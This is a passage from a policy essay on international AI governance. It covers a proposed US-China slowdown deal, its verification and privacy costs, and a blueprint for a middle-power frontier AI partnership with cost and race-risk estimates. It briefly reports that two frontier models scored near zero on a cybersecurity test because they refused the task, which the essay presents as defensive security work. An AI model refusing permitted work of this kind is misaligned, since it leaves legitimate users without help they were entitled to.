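The plan has no fixed way to settle disputes short of destruction. In one scenario set in 2031, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and shout at each other, and eventually both countries ban it. *Is it Actually a Deal?* asks why either government would put its economy at risk without knowing how such arguments would end. Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated adding more rules and would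 welcome a better design, but that even an unstructured deal improves on the present. He may be right, but rules matter more here than in an ordinary treaty because the final penalty would ruin both sides' investments.

### Who gets the benefits and who gets a say

Under the plan, everyone in the world can use the new models. In return for following the rules, other countries receive data centres, access to AI and part of the wealth it creates. They get little power, however, and Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

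The scenario predicts growth of about 85% a year by 2032–33. As AI takes over most office jobs, the American government pays every citizen a dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. If growth were much lower, the dividend would be too, and the plan would lose much of its appeal to people who had lost their jobs.

Growth could also restart the rivalry. If two economies began at the same size, and one grew by 150% a year and the other by 100%, the first would be about nine times the size of the second after ten years. The scenario therefore confines the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. By then the two governments would be inspecting each other's data centres and much of each other's industry.

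### Would Washington and Beijing accept the same terms?

Washington would find it hardest to accept the features of a deal that would attract Beijing. Friedman lists access to American algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up, and a place near the front of AI development after the slowdown. If the deal preserved a large American lead, China would see it as containment. Even perfect inspections would not help if one side found the terms unacceptable.

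The American worry is reasonable. A reader of the scenario pointed out that if the deal collapsed after China had caught up, dozens of laboratories might be close to superintelligence instead of one or two.

The AI Futures Project expects China to agree to a slowdown because it would otherwise lose the race, though Chinese leaders do not seem to see it that way yet. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and argues that this is unlikely to frighten them into accepting such intrusive inspections. China already leads in areas such as batteries, electricity and industrial robots. Friedman thinks Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

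Another reader complained that the scenario treats China as a single actor, when a deal that made ordinary Chinese people rich might reduce the power of the officials who had to sign it. The reply was that those officials would be in greater danger if America won.

Kokotajlo concedes that there would be much less reason to expect China to agree if it caught up, but says the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. This resembles Goldstein and Salib's argument that a close race favours a truce. Kokotajlo's point also implies that a deal is unlikely while American leaders feel safely ahead, unless they fear losing control of AI more than losing their lead.

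### Better algorithms

Counting chips becomes less useful as each chip can do more. Suppose the secret project has 500,000 chips, and better algorithms double what a chip can do every year. If the project learned of every improvement, its chips could do the work of 100 million in under eight years, matching all the research computing power in the scenario's 2029. Reaching that level would take about 11 years if only two-thirds of the doublings leaked, and about 23 if regulators also halved the rate of discovery.

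The plan slows work on algorithms and gets most of its progress from extra chips, because people can destroy chips if something goes wrong but can't make everyone forget an idea. One critic wanted to go further and criminalize spreading new findings about AI. Kokotajlo replied that this would restrict free speech and make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to it if there were enough political support and a way to limit the harm.

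Publication would remove some of the reward for inventing better algorithms, but researchers also like to publish. Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan's verification research, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Another critic thinks regulators could at most halve the pace, because they would be understaffed and busy with other complaints about AI, and companies would copy a risky method before anyone banned it.

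That critic would rather dismantle the factories and machines that make advanced chips, which are easier to police than ideas. If the deal then failed, rebuilding them might take 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo called this "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but pointed out that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner a much bigger advantage in a world with few other chips.

### The cost in freedom

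Inspectors who can see what a data centre is doing may also be able to read what people ask its AI. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would let the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s run AI without keeping any record of users' requests. Another 100 million could run with a weaker privacy guarantee, and up to 100 billion with no guarantee. At full scale, when the economy would do almost everything with AI, about one chip in a million would be completely private.

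Kokotajlo thinks surveillance would be worse if the race continued, because fewer companies would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. He also says the plan would still work if it allowed far more private use and didn't ban releasing the weights of advanced models. If so, governments should drop those restrictions from the start, since they are among the plan's most objectionable parts.

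The policy writer Séb Krier accused the AI Futures Project of central planning. In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the group replied that private companies would keep competing, that some limits would work through tradable permits, and that the American president already has the power to take over companies or block the release of models. The group accepted that Plan A gives governments a larger role in AI than they have now, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to handle that role badly.

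Publishing research would protect people from some abuses of power, because anyone could check how a company had trained its AI. It would not stop a government from reading people's messages to that AI. A reader also warned that two governments able to carry out Plan A could carry out the same plan without its privacy rules. The threat of having its data centres destroyed deters each government from cheating the other, but nothing similar deters the two from agreeing to spy on everyone else. Kokotajlo answers that a government could turn authoritarian under any of the plans. Under Plan A, however, such a government would already have the monitoring equipment in place.

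### Political will and diplomacy so far

Inspections can reassure a government that wants a deal and fears cheating, as in the stag hunt, but they can't make an unwilling government want one. Friedman adds that neither government is well suited to its role. The American president would need the help of Congress, the courts and private companies, while China would have to let outsiders audit work connected to its army. Friedman would begin with smaller steps, such as a crisis hotline, limited visits to civilian data centres, and looser export controls in return for cooperation.

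The incident channel that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is one such step. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" as the term for AI, so the name of their "Super Intelligence Dialogue" doesn't necessarily mean the talks are about limiting superintelligence.

The dialogue was planned to begin by the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether it had. Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that Xi had proposed working together on AI the day before the meeting. The two leaders took opposing positions, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen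 even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new American restrictions on chips would test the truce further.

An incident channel could help prevent a false alarm from becoming a crisis, and it requires little trust between the two sides. Plan A would require far more, and soon. To have monitoring equipment ready by 2030, the two countries would need to start preparing it by about 2028. They would also have to manage the supply of AI chips together, even though they cannot yet agree on which chips America should sell to China.

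## A frontier AI partnership of middle powers

Under Plan A, most countries would get AI and money from the United States and China but very little power. In November 2025, 29 researchers and policy experts, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposed in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) that some of these countries build frontier AI of their own. The paper calls them "AI bridge powers", though most other writers call them middle powers. They have strong researchers, useful data and some computing power, but none has enough to keep up with the frontier alone.

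### Dependency or weakness

The blueprint argues that these countries face a dilemma. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy their sensitive data, build its own values into the models, raise prices or cut off access. If they avoid those models to stay independent, they fall behind in productivity, science and military strength.

Seven months later, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic's other models stayed available, but a foreign ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would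 have had no warning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* lists this "kill-switch" moment among the reasons Canada now worries about depending on American companies.

### Four ways to get advanced AI

Abecassis and colleagues compare four options, in a table they adapted from an earlier proposal called *An Airbus for AI*.

| Option | How close to the frontier? | Does it protect independence? | Cost |
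|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Several months behind | No, the supplier can restrict access | Low at first |
| Adopt open models | More than six months behind | Partly | Low |
| Back a national champion | Behind, with efforts split between countries | Partly, but it may need foreign owners | High for each country |
| Form a partnership | Could reach it by pooling resources | Yes, through shared control | Shared |

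The comparison unfairly favors the partnership because it rates the partnership on what it might achieve and the other three options on what they already do. Open models are also a better choice than the table suggests. The blueprint acknowledges that some trail the frontier by only three months in certain capabilities, and a country that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running them whatever the developer does next.

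The blueprint makes a stronger case against relying on future open models. As models become more dangerous, governments may stop developers from publishing the weights, and Chinese laboratories already seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. A partnership would be insurance against the end of open releases. How much it is worth spending on one depends on how likely open releases are to end, and on whether the partnership could build a better model than the last good open one.

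### Chips, money and people

In October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 combined. The blueprint takes these figures from Epoch AI's data on chip clusters, which are far from complete. ChinaTalk's estimate for China is 2.8 million, 12 times as high. The figures therefore indicate each country's share better than its total, and even the shares are rough.

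Europe is adding computing capacity. JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 AI chips, and the European Union plans five "Gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. If each of those 500,000 chips were equivalent to two H100s, the Gigafactories together would roughly match the American figure for October 2025, but the United States will have far more by 2027.

The blueprint projects costs by extending past growth, in which the cost of the most expensive training run rose by a factor of 2.4 a year and that of the most expensive cluster by a factor of 1.9.

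| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

At the same rates, a run would cost about $38 billion in 2030 and a cluster about $74 billion. The plan for a Western-led project expected a single run to cost far more, $1 trillion, which shows how uncertain these costs are. Amodei had predicted runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, several times the blueprint's figure. A developer pays for many experiments and failed attempts in addition to its largest run.

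If the blueprint's projections are about right, a group that included Germany, Japan and France could afford to take part. They have not yet chosen to spend that much. The EU has committed a little over €20 billion, about the price of one leading cluster in 2028. Canada's government has promised C$2 billion for computing power, while Meta is investing C$13 billion in a single data centre in Alberta, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

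The partnership would depend on American chips however much money it had. Abecassis and colleagues concede in their notes that the plan assumes continued access to hardware sold largely by US companies. An export order like the one in June could therefore stop the partnership from expanding, though the partnership could keep using the chips it already owned. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines in return, but withholding them would hurt both sides.

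The blueprint is more optimistic about recruiting researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. Bridge powers might "call home" many of them with good salaries and a project they believed in. But that count includes people who left India or France decades ago and have built their lives in California. Citation counts also favor older papers, while much of the knowledge needed to train a frontier model is unpublished and belongs to the companies.

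### What Europe has built

The French company Mistral is the best test so far of what a European developer can do alone. Mistral announced on 6 October 2026 that it had trained its Large 4 model on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. The training took about two months, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). The article also reports that Mistral had raised €3 billion the month before. That would pay for roughly one leading training run at the blueprint's 2027 price. Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised more than twenty times as much.

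Downing's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026) reports that Large 4 is the best model from outside the United States and China, but that several Chinese open models beat it. The model scored 38 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, ranking 64th of 225 models. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis revised the index to rely more on private tests. Large 4 fell to 25, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's AI-written summary, *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026).

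Pooled computing power would probably produce a better model than Large 4, which Mistral trained on a small cluster, but that model would still be well short of the frontier. JUPITER has about six times as many chips as Mistral used, and a Gigafactory would have more than 25 times as many. The blueprint notes that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending much less than the leaders. But Meta struggled despite having plenty of chips, which the blueprint attributes partly to a shortage of leading researchers.

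A partnership that fell short of the frontier could still be useful. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Mistral pitches Large 4 to businesses that fear losing access to closed AI. These customers are paying for a model that nobody can take away, and they may accept a weaker one. But a Chinese open model would give them the same protection, if they trust it.

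### CERN or Airbus?

The blueprint cites CERN and Airbus as precedents, but they are quite different kinds of project.

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, in 1954, partly to keep physicists from leaving for America. Members contribute roughly in proportion to national income. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Publishing results is easy in particle physics because sharing a discovery doesn't make it less useful to its discoverers.

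Airbus started in 1970 as a French and German consortium to compete with the dominant American airliner manufacturers. Governments lent it money to develop new aircraft, and it repaid them from sales. It divided the work among its members' factories and kept its designs to itself.

The proposed partnership borrows CERN's system of contributions and its appeal to idealistic scientists, but its purpose is closer to Airbus's. It would probably license its models to members and protect its trade secrets. If it published everything, as CERN does, American and Chinese developers could use the results to stay ahead.

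Airbus took until 2003 to deliver more airliners in a year than Boeing. A partnership that had only a few years before AI becomes transformative could not wait that long. Intelsat shows that governments can set up a joint project quickly, but its most powerful member already had the best technology.

The history of Airbus also shows the danger of racing. In 2011 Boeing hurried to launch its 737 MAX after Airbus announced a more efficient rival. Two of the new planes crashed, killing 346 people, and a committee of the US House of Representatives later named the pressure to compete with Airbus as one of the causes. The crashes happened even though regulators have to certify every new aircraft design, and frontier AI has no comparable system.

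People have been calling for a "CERN for AI" for almost a decade. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested one in 2017, when the worry was that AI research had stalled. The next year, a group of European researchers co-founded by Holger Hoos, who is also an author of the blueprint, took up the idea to stop Europe from falling behind. The blog post *Building a democratic global governance of AI through a public private consortium* lists later versions, including DeepMind's proposal for a "Frontier AI Collaborative", Bengio's for a network of laboratories, and a 2023 proposal for a multinational AGI consortium. The consortium would have had a monopoly on the most advanced AI, so it would have ended the race instead of joining it. In 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the Gigafactory plan to a CERN for AI, although the plan's main aim was to make Europe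 more competitive.

### A bargaining position or another competitor?

The partnership would unite countries that could not race alone and enter them in the race against the United States and China. In Brundage's terms, it would run alongside existing AI development without consolidating it. Extra teams usually make a race more dangerous in the 2013 race model. A third team raises the average risk from 67% to 75% when enmity and μ are both 1 and the teams know each other's capabilities.

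That average assumes the new team is likely to be as capable as the others, but a partnership would start well behind. In an invented example, the leading team is American and has a capability of 1.0. China has a capability of 0.8 and an enmity of 0.8. The partnership and the United States have a lower enmity of 0.4 towards each other.

| Partnership's capability | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
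|---|---|---|
| No partnership | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 1.05, so it leads | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 1.2, so it leads by more | 0.5 | 50% |

The partnership can get closer to the leader than China can without adding danger, because it has less to lose if the Americans win. With the Americans at 1, a partnership between 0.9 and 1.1 makes the race more dangerous, even if it comes first. It would have to get more than 0.1 ahead of the Americans to make the race safer than it was before. Abecassis and colleagues hope to "track or even surpass the AI frontier", but this model predicts harm if the partnership stays close to the frontier or only just passes it.

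They also say the partnership could have influence without leading the race. Its models would be "valuable cards" in negotiations over global rules and would make it harder for the United States or China to set those rules alone. If the partnership used this influence to broker a deal that cut China's enmity to 0.5, the leader's safety could rise from 0.25 to 0.4, and the risk would fall to 60%. But this would work only if the partnership's own capability were no more than 0.84. At 0.9, it would replace China as the rival that stops the leader from being careful.

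The partnership can serve as a bargaining chip to slow the race only if its members are willing to give it up. The blueprint promises them economic growth, stronger armed forces and guaranteed access to AI, and governments that had paid for these benefits would find it hard to trade them for a slowdown. They might instead use their bargaining power to get more computer chips.

According to the blueprint, the partnership would make other developers safer by attracting researchers who want to work somewhere responsible. This is the same idea as Amodei's race to the top, and it has the same weakness of favouring precautions that barely slow development. In the Chicago model of competing firms, a public laboratory can also help, but only if it is cautious.

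Commercial pressure could push the other way, because a newcomer has a reason to offer whatever the leaders refuse to. On one cybersecurity test, Mistral's Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral presents this as an advantage for defenders, who often need to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it. Mistral also let security experts and state authorities test the model before it published the weights, but attackers can still use the same skill.

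As a compromise, the partnership could promise to stay some distance behind the leader. Members would have a reliable fallback if a supplier cut them off, and the leader would have no reason to hurry. Abecassis and colleagues reject following as a strategy because it needs constant subsidies and leaves the whole economy with worse AI. They also fear that the gap will widen once AI does most AI research. Those are real drawbacks, but the partnership may end up behind anyway, and a public promise would at least remove the leader's reason to hurry.

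### What middle powers are doing instead

Canada backed a national champion and pooled computing power in the same week of October 2026. On 29 October it promised to invest up to C$1.6 billion in the AI company Cohere, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). The next day it joined the European supercomputing programme, which gives Canadian researchers and businesses access to the JUPITER supercomputer, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). In their *Joint Statement* (2026), Canada and the European Union promise to work together on computing infrastructure, data and models. This could be the start of a partnership, but sharing a supercomputer is much easier than agreeing on one model to train with it.

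Some proposals would have middle powers cooperate without joining the race to the frontier. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan recommend shared projects on problems where good data and technology already exist. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, Bello (2026), who also co-wrote the blueprint, wants Canada and the EU to jointly demand information about the most capable unreleased models.

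American companies have reason to listen, because they want to sell in both markets. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed a declaration on AI safety and security in November, alongside Canada and other countries (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). But the US government could forbid the companies to share what they know, much as it barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June. Canada and Europe could then threaten to stop buying American AI, which would be a much more believable threat if they had a decent model of their own.
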